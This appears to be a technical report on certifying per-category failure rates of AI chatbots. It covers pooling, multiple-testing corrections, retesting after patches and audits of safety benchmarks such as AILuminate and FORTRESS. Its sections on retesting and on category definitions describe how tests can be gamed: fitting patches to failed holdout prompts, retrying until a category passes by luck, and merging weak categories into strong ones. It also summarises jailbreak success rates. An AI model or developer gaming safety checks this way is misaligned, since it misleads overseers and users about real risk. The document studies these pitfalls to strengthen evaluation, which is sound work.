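Horseshoe shrinkage looks as reliable as using each subgroup's own data in the first column, but that column is an average and hides subgroups with coverage far below the target. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) also found such subgroups, and calls their low coverage the "price" of shorter intervals. The averages reported in the AI evaluations can hide the same problem. Kawano and colleagues average over task types to get 93–95% coverage on their benchmark, and Herlihy and colleagues also average over groups.

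The estimates have a similar bias. In data on speech recognition, Herlihy and colleagues found the highest error rates for Black men and the lowest for white women, and shrinkage moved both estimates towards the average. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method tends to underestimate disparity, which could make a system look fairer than it is.

### Can checks or wider priors fix this?

One reply is to test the shrinkage model on held-out data. Miller and colleagues found that an overly simple model could give worse estimates than the groups' own data, even for some larger groups. They therefore check whether the model predicts new cases in each group as well as a simple summary of that group's own data does. If the model does worse, they revise it or use the group's own data instead.

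Kawano and colleagues developed a score for choosing between methods without setting aside a separate validation sample. On the chatbot conversations, the score estimated the chosen method's error at 1.07 times its true value, while the alternatives overstated the error by factors of 2.6 to 4. But they weight each kind of conversation by its share of the traffic, so a rare category hardly affects the result. No check on held-out data can help much either when a category has only 24 tests and no failures, because a category with a 5% failure rate has a 29% chance of passing all 24.

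Another reply is to use a wider prior that allows a category to differ from the others. Statisticians have studied such priors for basket trials, which test one cancer drug on patients who have different cancers but share a mutation. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) explain in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* that borrowing pulls the estimate for a cancer that does not respond to the drug towards the estimates for those that do, so researchers too often conclude that the drug works for it. One model they compare, EXNEX, gives each cancer some probability, usually 50%, of being unrelated to the others.

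This changes the result for the 24 clean tests surprisingly little. If there is a 50% chance that the category is unrelated to the others, and its failure rate would then be equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the upper bound rises only from 1.33% to 1.7%. The rise is small because 24 clean tests are strong evidence that the category resembles the rest. A category that does would have an 89% chance of producing them, compared with 4% for an unrelated one.

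That reasoning rules out very high failure rates but not moderate ones. If the evaluator instead thinks there is a 20% chance that the category has its own weakness and fails 5% of the time, the upper bound becomes 5%. The same 24 tests can therefore support a bound of 1.33%, 1.7% or 5%, depending on the evaluator's prior beliefs. Daniells and colleagues found the standard EXNEX model too insensitive to differences between cancers and propose a version that borrows less when the results look different. But a failure rate of 0.5% would also usually produce no failures in 24 tests, so their version would not help here.

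### Borrowing with an exact guarantee

Hoff describes intervals that use data from other groups and still have exactly 95% coverage for each group, if the data within each group are normally distributed. For radon measurements from 916 homes in 82 counties, these intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones in 77 counties. The ordinary intervals were 30% wider on average.

This gain does not carry over to safety certificates. A two-sided interval divides its 5% error allowance between being too high and being too low, and the other counties' data can guide the division. An upper bound already uses the full 5% on one side, so there is nothing to divide. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proves that borrowing can't make a one-sided test of a failure rate more likely to succeed if the test's error rate must stay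 at or below 5%.

In the proof, the outside data are already fixed, so any rule for issuing a certificate depends only on the category's own results. Among all such rules with an error rate of at most 5%, the ordinary test is the most likely to certify a good category. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with a trial of 40 children, in which researchers want to show that more than 20% respond to a drug. The ordinary test requires 13 responses. If good results in adults led the researchers to accept 12, the chance of a false conclusion would be almost 9%.

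A category with no failures needs 299 tests to be certified at a 1% limit, however safe the other categories are. Borrowing evidence from them could reduce this number only if the evaluator accepted a higher error rate for categories that turn out to differ from the rest.

Pooled estimates are still useful for deciding what to test next, and Miller and colleagues suggest using them to show which groups need more data. Wolbers and colleagues considered a scenario where the drug worked in every subgroup except one, and checked how often each method ranked that subgroup last. Estimates from each subgroup's own data ranked it last 51% of the time. The horseshoe method, a type of shrinkage, did so 65% of the time, but ridge regression, another shrinkage method, did so only 20% of the time.

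A pooled estimate can also help set the size of the next test. If the small category's true failure rate is about 0.5%, a test of 299 prompts would have no failures only 22% of the time, so the evaluator should plan a larger test that allows a few failures. The certificate would then rest only on fresh prompts from that category, so even a badly wrong pooled estimate would not make a false certificate more likely.

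### When pooling is defensible

Pooling makes most sense when there are many categories, they fail for similar reasons, and mistakes are easy to reverse. Suppose a company has 300 types of customer question and 24 tests of each. The individual bounds of 11.7% are almost useless, and certifying every type on its own results at a 1% limit would take at least 89,700 tests, even without correcting for the number of types. If the prior is right, about 15 of the 300 pooled bounds would be too low. The company may accept that if the harm is small and complaints quickly reveal which bounds are wrong.

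Pooling is hard to defend for a rare, severe harm whose failures have a different cause from those in the other categories. If a separate filter blocks requests about biological weapons, the system's low failure rate on insults and tax advice provides no evidence about whether that filter works. The harm is also too severe for the evaluator to wait for real failures to correct the estimate.

The evaluator therefore has to justify treating the categories as similar. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* describes establishing similarity as the main practical difficulty for drug and device companies that want to borrow from earlier studies. A shared feature is not enough to establish it. In the trial of the cancer drug vemurafenib, all the patients' tumors had mutations at the same place in one gene, yet *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian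 basket trial designs by effective sample size* cites the trial as a typical case in which pooling was questionable.

Borrowing from an earlier version of the same system is risky even though the category stays the same, because results can change substantially from one generation to the next. This is true of both medical devices and language models. An evaluator who had relied heavily on Claude Opus 4.6's results for illegal and controlled substances would have badly underestimated the failure rate of the later Claude Mythos Preview.

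## What if the system is adjusted until every category passes?

When a category fails certification, the developer will usually change the system, perhaps with new instructions, a stricter filter or a retrained model, and test it again. Each retest gives a category whose failure rate is still too high another chance to pass by luck, so the risk of a false certificate grows with the number of attempts as well as the number of categories.

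A category with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 1.7% chance of passing a single test that allows one failure in 600 prompts. If the developer tries 20 patches that make no difference and tests each on 600 fresh prompts, the chance that the category passes at least once is

$$1-(1-0.017)^{20}\approx 29\%$$

After 41 patches, the chance is slightly above 50%. Someone who sees only the successful test can't distinguish it from the only test of a good system.

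Choosing among many settings causes the same problem, because the setting that looks best probably does so partly by chance. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) simulated a ride-hailing company that chooses where to pay drivers extra without reducing service too much in underserved areas. When the company relied on plain estimates of that loss, 16% of the plans it selected were unsafe. When it used bounds that held for all plans at once and allowed for bias in the estimates, 2 of 3,571 selected plans were unsafe, but it selected no plan in about a quarter of the simulations.

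Kim and colleagues also point out that capping the overall chance of an unsafe selection at 5% does not limit the share of selected plans that are unsafe. In the useless-patch example, every version that passes is bad, however strict the test.

### Reusing the same prompts

Reusing the 600 prompts does no harm if the patches change nothing, since the same prompts then produce the same failures. Reuse is misleading when the developer uses those failures to design the patches. A category with a 1% failure rate produces six failures on average. If the developer blocks the exact wording of five of those six prompts, the category passes with one failure, although its failure rate on new prompts is still about 1%. If the patches had no effect and each attempt used fresh prompts, the category would take 59 attempts on average to pass.

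The developer can cause the same damage without reading any failures, by keeping only the changes that improve the score. This gradually fits the system to those particular prompts.

A limited form of reuse is safe if the developer learns very little from each test. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* describes a method, CRISP, that repeatedly rewrites the instructions of an attack filter. The rewriting program sees examples only from the training data. A separate procedure handles the certification data:

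1. It computes an upper bound on the share of missed attacks from the training data. If this is above the limit, it rejects the instructions without using the certification data.
2. Otherwise, it computes a bound from the certification data. If this is lower than the training bound, it reveals only the training bound.
3. If not, it reveals a rounded figure and charges the failed check to an error budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

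The paper compares this with writing 20 sets of instructions in advance and testing each at a twentieth of the allowed error. With limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on missed attacks, the fixed list produced a certified filter in 8 of 12 cases and CRISP in all 12. CRISP also certified a filter on 49 of 50 random splits of one dataset at a limit of 20%, and all 49 filters stayed within the limit on separate test data.

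A certified filter may still block many harmless inputs. In one case with a 10% limit, CRISP's filter let through only 58% of them, compared with 84% for the best certified filter from the fixed list. The limits are also far looser than 1%. The method controls a single failure rate, and the paper leaves policies with several categories as an open problem.

### Learn then Test

A developer who can list the settings in advance can use a simpler method. Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos and colleagues developed in 2021, works as follows:

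1. Finish training the system and list the settings to consider, such as ten levels of strictness for a filter.
2. Run every setting on the holdout prompts and compute a p-value for each.
3. Control the family-wise error rate over the settings. With a Bonferroni correction for ten settings, each needs a p-value of at most 0.5%.
4. Deploy any setting that passes, or none if they all fail.

With 95% confidence, every setting that passes is within the limit. The developer can therefore choose whichever one is most helpful, even if they measure helpfulness on the same data. All ten settings can share the same prompts because the developer fixed the list of settings beforehand and the correction allows for any dependence between the tests.

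For several categories, a setting's p-value is the largest of its category p-values, since one bad category is enough to make the setting bad. Ten settings and twelve categories produce 120 results but only ten of these combined p-values, so the developer corrects for 10 and not for 120. At a 1% limit, the difference is considerable:

| Claim | Error level for each test | Prompts per category, no failures |
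|---|---|---|
| One setting is below the limit in all twelve categories | 5% | 299 |
| Each setting that passes, out of ten, is below the limit in all twelve | 0.5% | 528 |
| Separate bounds for all 120 combinations | 0.042% | 775 |

The separate bounds require more prompts, but unlike the combined p-values, they could show that a setting is safe for fraud even if it didn't pass for weapons.

As before, allowing for a few chance failures takes a larger test. With about 1,410 prompts per category and five failures allowed in each, a setting that fails 0.1% of the time in every category has a 96% chance of passing. That is about the same chance as a single setting has with 913 prompts.

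*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Learn then Test with a new method for deciding when a language model should withhold an answer. Learn then Test tries 20 thresholds with a Bonferroni correction and deploys the largest that passes. It retained more answers than a version of the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons. Its guarantee applies to the particular threshold the developer deploys, while the new method's guarantee limits the error rate on average over possible calibration samples.

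### Testing settings in order

If a stricter filter reduces failures in every category, the developer can test the settings in a fixed order, from strictest to most permissive, and stop at the first that fails. The developer then doesn't have to divide the 5%.

With 600 prompts per category, each setting can then pass with one failure in every category, whereas the correction for ten settings allows none. If the four strictest settings pass and the fifth has three failures in one category, the developer can deploy the fourth, which will probably block the fewest legitimate requests of the four.

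Ordered testing's advantage over Bonferroni grows with the number of settings. In one image-recognition task, Angelopoulos and colleagues considered 1,001 thresholds with a total error allowance of 10%. Bonferroni allows about 0.01% for each threshold, while ordered testing uses the full 10% at every step.

According to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), the certificates remain valid even if the failure rate doesn't change steadily along the order in which settings are tested, but the test may then stop before it reaches the good settings. A developer who is unsure where those are can start at several points and divide the error allowance among them.

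### When one category improves at another's expense

When a change helps one category and harms another, the settings have no obvious order. For instance, a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide will reveal fewer dangerous methods, but it may fail more often to direct people to help, in which case the strictest setting for one failure is among the worst for the other.

*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* splits the data to decide the order in which to test settings. It uses the first part to find the settings that no other setting beats on every measure, and ranks them by their largest estimated p-value. It then tests them in that order on the second part, without a correction. The paper uses this method to speed up a language model by skipping parts of its computation, with 6,480 combinations of settings. In one experiment, the goal was to limit the loss of accuracy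 both overall and in the worst category of text. In another, choosing settings with uncorrected tests broke the accuracy limit more than the permitted 10% of the time, while the corrected methods stayed within that 10%.

In *MultiRisk*, Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2025) consider filters that act one after another, each with a limit on the loss from its interventions. Making the first filter more lenient lowers its loss but leaves more cases for the second to handle. They set the filters' thresholds in order of priority and argue that Learn then Test is too conservative for this problem. Their method gets closer to each limit, but it controls only expected losses, so a developer with one calibration sample doesn't get 95% confidence that the resulting thresholds stay within the limits.

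Neither method can help if no setting is good enough in every category. The developer then has to improve the system itself or drop a category from its permitted uses.

### C-SafeGen: certifying a set of guardrail settings

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies the same idea to a language model paired with a second model, the guardrail, which checks its answers as they appear. If a passage looks unsafe, the system deletes it and generates a new one. The settings include how readily the system replaces passages.

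Each setting gets a share of the allowed error, and the shares add up to the total. Settings with p-values below their shares are certified, and with the chosen confidence, every certified setting meets the limit. Kang and colleagues tested this with a limit of 10% on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, using two sizes of Llama model. Every setting they evaluated had an observed risk below 10%, and settings that deleted passages more readily had lower risks.

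The 10% refers to the guardrail's own average estimate of the probability that an answer is unsafe. The same guardrail removes bad passages and defines the risk, so it would neither remove nor count a type of harm that it doesn't recognize. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the guardrail's quality. The certificate also covers only overall risk, so a category that makes up a tenth of the prompts could fail every time.

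### RubricWorld: dividing confidence over rounds

In *RUBRICWORLD*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) repeatedly edit the instructions a language model follows when grading students' work. Before accepting an edit, they test it on answers that no earlier round used for certification. The edit must correct at least 80% of the errors it targets and spoil at most 8% of the previously correct decisions at each score boundary they choose to check.

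With three boundaries, this takes four bounds, one for corrections and one at each boundary for new errors. At 95% confidence for the whole edit, each bound has an error level of 1.25%. The test then needs at least 53 previously correct decisions at each boundary, none of which the edit spoils, and 20 targeted errors, all of which it corrects.

This confidence applies to one edit. Pu and colleagues say that a claim about several rounds requires dividing the error allowance further. For five rounds, the minimum numbers rise to 72 and 27. For a hundred rounds, the length of their longest experiment, the same formula gives 108 and 41.

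Using certification instead of just checking the observed rates reduced the share of correct decisions that became wrong from 7.8% to 3.2%, though overall grading was slightly worse. The edits that the system selected for testing corrected only 16.2% of their targeted errors on average, so at most about a fifth of those edits could have corrected 80% or more. The experiments also tested educational grading rather than safety.

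### Retesting after a fix

A developer can try any number of patches on development prompts without using up the error budget. Only versions tested on certification prompts count as attempts. A developer who tries 20 patches in development and certifies only the best one needs 299 clean prompts per category, the same number as for a system that passes the first time.

If that version fails, the next one needs fresh prompts and its own share of the 5%. The developer may use everything learned from the failed test to design the next version. Because the new prompts weren't used in the design, a bad version's chance of passing is still at most the share set aside for it, and the shares add up to at most 5%.

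If the developer knows the maximum number of attempts, they can divide the 5% equally among them. Otherwise, they can give the *j*th attempt a share proportional to 1/*j*², scaled so that the shares never add up to more than 5%. The table gives the requirement for a single claim about all categories at a 1% limit.

| Attempt | Error level, shrinking shares | Clean prompts per category | Clean prompts, 5% split equally over 20 attempts |
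|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 348 | 597 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 486 | 597 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 668 | 597 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 806 | 597 |
| 20 | 0.0076% | 944 | 597 |

The developer must choose the schedule before the first test. In the twelve-category example, a developer who tested the original system at the full 5% level has no error budget left to test a repaired version. Under the shrinking schedule, the first test would still allow one failure in 600 prompts, but the second would allow none. The developer should therefore make the second test larger. With about 1,350 prompts per category and five failures allowed, a version that fails 0.1% of the time in every category would pass about 97% of the time.

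The second test has to include the categories that passed the first time, because their results come from the old version. The effect of a change can be unpredictable. Pu and colleagues report that the same edit raised grading accuracy from 27.4% to 33.6% when it followed one earlier edit, but lowered it from 28.6% to 25.4% when it followed another. Rerunning the old prompts is a quick way to find new problems, but passing them can't replace a test on fresh prompts.

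Medical regulators face the same problem when companies keep updating diagnostic software. Small losses can accumulate over a series of approved updates, a problem researchers call bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations that bio-creep regularly occurred under approval rules without guaranteed error rates. Rules that managed an error budget over the whole series controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates.

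Those rules assume that the patients and the source of data stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that such error budgets lose their guarantee when the data change over time. For a chatbot, new kinds of attack could have this effect. The developer would then need prompts that represent the new attacks, even if the system hadn't changed.

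## What do published AI safety evaluations establish about each category?

Many published AI safety evaluations are too small to show that every category has a failure rate below 1%, even if the system never fails. They typically use a suite, which is a fixed set of test prompts that testers can reuse across systems.

AILuminate is the suite closest to the twelve-category example. It covers 12 hazard categories, ranging from violent crime to unqualified medical or legal advice (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). For official grading, MLCommons, the nonprofit association that runs AILuminate, uses 1,000 confidential prompts per category, with a separate set of that size for each language. MLCommons also tests jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, using 1,200 public prompts, about 100 per hazard, as the baseline.

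Other suites have fewer prompts in each category. *SafetyFlow* (2025) presents a suite that AI agents built automatically, with 23,446 prompts in 51 categories and 265 subcategories. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has 500 expert-written prompts about national security and public safety, in ten categories that range from 9 prompts (illegal weapons) to 87 (terrorism). *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), now mainly of historical interest, took 314 categories from government regulations and company policies but has only 5,694 prompts.

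The table shows the 95% upper bounds on failure rates that each suite could support if a system had no failures. The bounds assume independent prompts and use average category sizes for SafetyFlow and AIR-Bench.

| Suite | Categories | Prompts in each | Bound for each on its own | Bound with Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, official prompts | 12 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.55% |
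| AILuminate, public baseline | 12 | about 100 | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| *SafetyFlow*, categories | 51 | about 460 | 0.65% | 1.5% |
| *SafetyFlow*, subcategories | 265 | about 88 | 3.3% | 9.3% |
| FORTRESS, public prompts | 10 | 9 to 87 | 3.4% to 28% | 5.9% to 44% |
| *AIR-Bench 2024* (historical) | 314 | about 18 | 15% | 38% |

Only AILuminate's official prompts could certify every category at a 1% limit with the correction, and they would still do so with two failures per hazard. FORTRESS has 30 prompts on biological weapons. A system that passed all of them could still have a failure rate of 9.5% on such prompts, or 16% with the correction. (The ten category counts in FORTRESS add up to 483, although there are 500 prompts and some can belong to several categories, so a few counts may be too low.)

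FORTRESS also reports an average risk score instead of a failure rate. Graders answer four to seven yes-or-no questions about each response, so an evaluator would have to decide which answers count as a failure before computing a failure rate.

*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes an index that scores 56 models on five evaluations, including a version of FORTRESS. The index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. A model can therefore offset failures on harmful requests by answering more harmless ones, and the combined score does not bound the failure rate in any category.

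### Kaur's audit and reporting form

Kaur assessed eight suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. Seven, including AdvBench with 520, have at least the 299 prompts needed to bound a failure rate below 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. The five suites that Kaur names all predate 2025.

These comparisons use the size of the whole suite. The largest suite, a Chinese version of the multiple-choice test SafetyBench, has 300 questions in each of seven categories. If a model gave no wrong answers, the upper bound on its failure rate in each category would be 0.99% when that category is considered alone, and 1.6% after correcting for all seven.

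Kaur also made a preliminary review of nine documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta described their models. Only one result was reported with exact numbers of both failures and tests, presumably Claude 2's 4 failures in 328 prompts, since the Claude 2 document is among the nine. The newest document is from May 2025, so the review does not cover current system cards. But the missing numbers matter for any card, because a perfect score, such as Claude Opus 5's on child safety, bounds the failure rate at about 5% if it comes from 60 independent prompts and 0.05% if it comes from 6,000.

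Kaur proposes a form with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in once for each harm category and model. The developer would report the exact counts, the unit of counting, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between related prompts. The developer would also report an exact 95% upper bound, a second bound that allows for the correlation, and the strongest claim that the results support.

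Several fields cover how well the test finds harm. Kaur wants developers to run the test on a model known to have the dangerous ability, because a clean result means little if the test would miss the harm even in that model. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to give equally strong evidence that a harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers try, because each attempt builds on the last.

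The form does not correct for the number of categories, so the bounds on twelve completed forms would not all hold at once with 95% confidence. Adding fields for the number of categories in the evaluation and the error level of each bound would fix this. With the correction for twelve categories, 520 clean prompts per category give a bound of 1.05% instead of 0.57%. A bound of 0.1% requires 5,478 clean prompts per category instead of 2,995, or about 65,700 in total.

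### How AILuminate turns results into grades

AILuminate grades a system overall and for each hazard, using the percentage of responses that violate its standard. Except for the top grade, the scale depends on how a reference system performs:

| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's |
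| Fair | At least 1.5 times but less than 3 times the reference system's |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference system's |

To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two scores. It does this separately for each hazard, so the same grade can mean very different failure rates on different hazards. If the reference fails 4% of the time on defamation and 0.4% on weapons, a system that fails 1.9% of the time on defamation is graded "Very Good", while one that fails 0.8% of the time on weapons is graded "Fair".

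An "Excellent" grade for a hazard does not show that the true rate is below 0.1%. A system can get that grade with one violation in 1,000 prompts, which gives an upper bound of 0.47%, or 0.76% after correcting for twelve hazards. If a system's true rate were 0.3% in every hazard, it would have about a 20% chance of an "Excellent" in any one hazard and a 93% chance of at least one across all twelve. The overall grade shows even less about each hazard, because "Excellent" allows 12 violations in 12,000 prompts. All 12 could be in the same hazard, where the observed rate would be 1.2%. These cases are hypothetical so far. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that no system had earned the top grade in either the original benchmark or the jailbreak draft.

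Ghosh and colleagues name three sources of uncertainty: the choice of prompts, random variation in a system's responses, and mistakes by the AI models that grade those responses. They consider grading mistakes the largest source, and their published error bands cover only these mistakes. The bands therefore leave out the sampling error that an upper bound accounts for.

MLCommons designed the graders to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many acceptable responses. Suppose the reference scores 4% and a system scores 7%, which is "Fair". If most of the flagged responses might be acceptable, the system's true rate could be as low as 1.8%, which would be "Very Good", and the band would cover three grades. Ghosh and colleagues say this can happen, but they expect the error to affect the reference too and so partly cancel out. MLCommons says the graders' error rates in the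 jailbreak draft are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

False alarms can also keep a safe system from being certified. If the graders wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable responses, a system with no violations would appear to have about ten in 1,000 prompts. Its upper bound would be 1.7%, above a 1% limit. People would have to check the flagged responses, and a sample of the others to estimate how many violations the graders missed.

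AILuminate also simplifies its hazard results by counting each violation under the hazard the prompt was written for. If a prompt about defamation leads the system to help with fraud, the failure counts towards defamation.

### How benchmarks treat uncertainty and severity

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). They classified the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

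| What the benchmark does | Number out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges uncertainty | 198 |
| Uses pass-or-fail rates as its main or only measure | 166 |
| Tests single exchanges instead of conversations | 143 |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 |
| Gives a principled justification for those levels | 14 |

Most of the 198 benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty in a disclaimer. Some report confidence intervals, but a typical benchmark gives only a single percentage. Yu and colleagues also criticize relying on pass-or-fail rates because they ignore severity. However, the standard methods for bounding failure rates need pass-or-fail results, and an evaluator can account for severity by setting stricter limits for more severe failures. The lack of justified severity levels is a bigger problem because it leaves evaluators with little basis for choosing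 those limits.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying each category's failure rate by how common such requests are in real conversations. For an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, they multiply a 2.2% failure rate on self-harm by a frequency of 5 in 10,000 requests, which gives about one failure per 100,000 requests of all kinds. By the same formula, the model would fail on violence and extremism in 0.15% of all requests and on sexual content in 0.90%. The paper prints 1.15% and 0.12%, respectively, so the two results seem to be swapped.

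This calculation helps show where most failures occur. It is a poor guide to safety for people in a rare category, because somebody who asks about self-harm faces the 2.2% rate, not one in 100,000. It also assumes the benchmark's prompts resemble real requests in the same category.

### A certified failure rate in regulation

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that no major regulatory framework for AI gives a number for acceptable risk. It proposes a certificate modeled on aviation, where the limit for a safety-critical function is one failure per billion hours. A public authority would set the acceptable failure rate and the conditions under which it applies. The developer would then have to show that an upper bound on the system's failure rate does not exceed the acceptable rate.

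Levy and Perl would compute the bound with an existing method called gRoMA, which does not need access to the inside of a model:

1. Draw inputs at random from one category, such as images of pedestrians, and keep those that the system classifies correctly.
2. Add random disturbances to each input many times and record the system's highest confidence in a wrong answer.
3. Fit a normal distribution to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and use it to estimate how often a disturbance would cause an error.
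4. Average the estimates for the category and add a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality.

For a system with several categories, the certificate uses a second average, which weights each category's result by how often that category occurs in use. Like any overall rate, this average can hide frequent failures in a rare category. With an overall limit of 0.1%, the system could fail 10% of the time in a category that makes up 1% of use.

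Levy and Perl's example of an automatic braking system comes closer to setting separate limits. It divides the acceptable risk among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, and gives each its own maximum failure rate. But they do not divide the allowance for statistical error in the same way, so the bounds would not all hold at once with the stated confidence.

The paper calls Hoeffding's inequality "notoriously conservative" and acknowledges that it could force developers to retrain or abandon systems that are safe enough. The inequality adds the same margin even when the estimated failure rate is zero, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 15,000 inputs, compared with 299 for an exact bound. With a Bonferroni correction for twelve categories, each category needs about 27,400 inputs instead of 546. At 99% confidence, a limit of one in a billion would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs,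 compared with 4.6 billion pass-or-fail tests. No developer could collect that many images, and the braking example is an illustration with no measurements from a real system.

The method also starts from inputs that the system gets right, so it leaves out errors that occur without any disturbance. Levy and Perl report that language models' confidence values often do not fit a normal distribution when the disturbances are typing errors, in which case the formal guarantee fails. For a chatbot, exact bounds on pass-or-fail results would be simpler and take fewer tests.

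### What a rule must say about categories

A legal limit on failure rates does little unless the rule specifies who defines the categories. A developer who defines them can hide a weak category by merging it with strong ones. In the twelve-category example, the developer could combine the category that had nine failures with three that had none. The merged category would have nine failures in 2,400 prompts and an upper bound of 0.82%, even after correcting for the nine categories now on the list, so it would pass a 1% limit.

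A regulator or standards body should therefore set a minimum list before testing, and developers could add to it. Some exemptions make sense. For instance, AILuminate's standard lets testers leave out sexual content when it is not a hazard in the intended use. The developer should have to justify any exemption before seeing results.

The rule must also specify whether every category has the same limit. A stricter limit for the most severe harms can be feasible if the others stay at 1%. With the correction for twelve categories, a weapons category with a 0.1% limit needs 5,478 prompts without a failure, and the other eleven need 546 each. The total is 11,484, slightly fewer than AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts. AILuminate's equal division gives each category 1,000 prompts, which is too few to establish the weapons limit. Even without the correction, 1,000 prompts without a failure give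 a bound of 0.30%.

The right error rate to control depends on what the certificate permits. If a developer may sell the system only when every category passes, the regulator doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, and each category could have up to four failures in 1,000 prompts. If the regulator can approve the system for some uses and not others, each approval is a separate claim. Controlling the family-wise error rate with Bonferroni would then allow only two failures per category. False discovery rate control would be hard to defend because a hospital may rely on a single approval.

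The regulator also has to count attempts. Levy and Perl require a new certificate after every material update. After a failed attempt, they expect the developer to retrain the system and try again, but they don't set an error budget for the whole series of attempts.

### Prompts written to elicit harm

One objection to all of these bounds is that experts write the prompts to provoke harmful answers, so the prompts are not a random sample of what people ask. A bound of 0.55% for one of AILuminate's hazards would then apply only to AILuminate's prompts. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* makes a similar point. It says that the tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a good result shows only that the testers found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe.

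The objection is correct about failure rates in real use, which could be higher or lower than the suite's rate. Ordinary users rarely ask for anything as dangerous as the suite's prompts do, but determined attackers can cause failures much more often than those prompts. AILuminate's prompts imitate naive and moderately knowledgeable users. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, a program that adapted its prompts to the model raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks.

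The result can also depend on how researchers found their prompts. Knight and colleagues wrote theirs while attacking existing models, and they warn that such prompts may be harder for models similar to the ones attacked. To reduce this bias, they spread their attacks roughly evenly across developers.

Still, a bound can apply beyond the prompts tested. MLCommons drew its practice and official prompts at random from the same pool, so a bound from the official prompts also applies to the pool. A developer can use it to predict how the system would do on another random selection from that pool.

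The suite also supports comparisons between systems that answer the same prompts. Ghosh and colleagues recommend using AILuminate as a baseline and to track changes, but small changes are hard to detect. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Correcting for twelve categories raises this to about 7,200 per model in each category. With 1,000 prompts per hazard, an evaluator would almost certainly detect a rise from 1% to 5%, even with the correction.

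Kaur's figure assumes a separate sample of prompts for each model. Testers can often use fewer prompts if they run the old and new versions on the same ones and look only at those where the results differ. If the new version is no worse overall, each difference is at least as likely to favor it as to count against it. Five differences would then all count against it by chance at most about 3% of the time, so that result is enough to show a regression in one category chosen in advance. Testers checking twelve categories would need eight differences in a single category, all against the new version.

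AILuminate's grades are less suitable for detecting regressions, because they depend on a reference system that will probably improve over time. A system could then drop from "Good" to "Fair" without any change in its responses, or get worse and keep its grade. Developers should instead compare failure counts on the same prompts, with the same graders.
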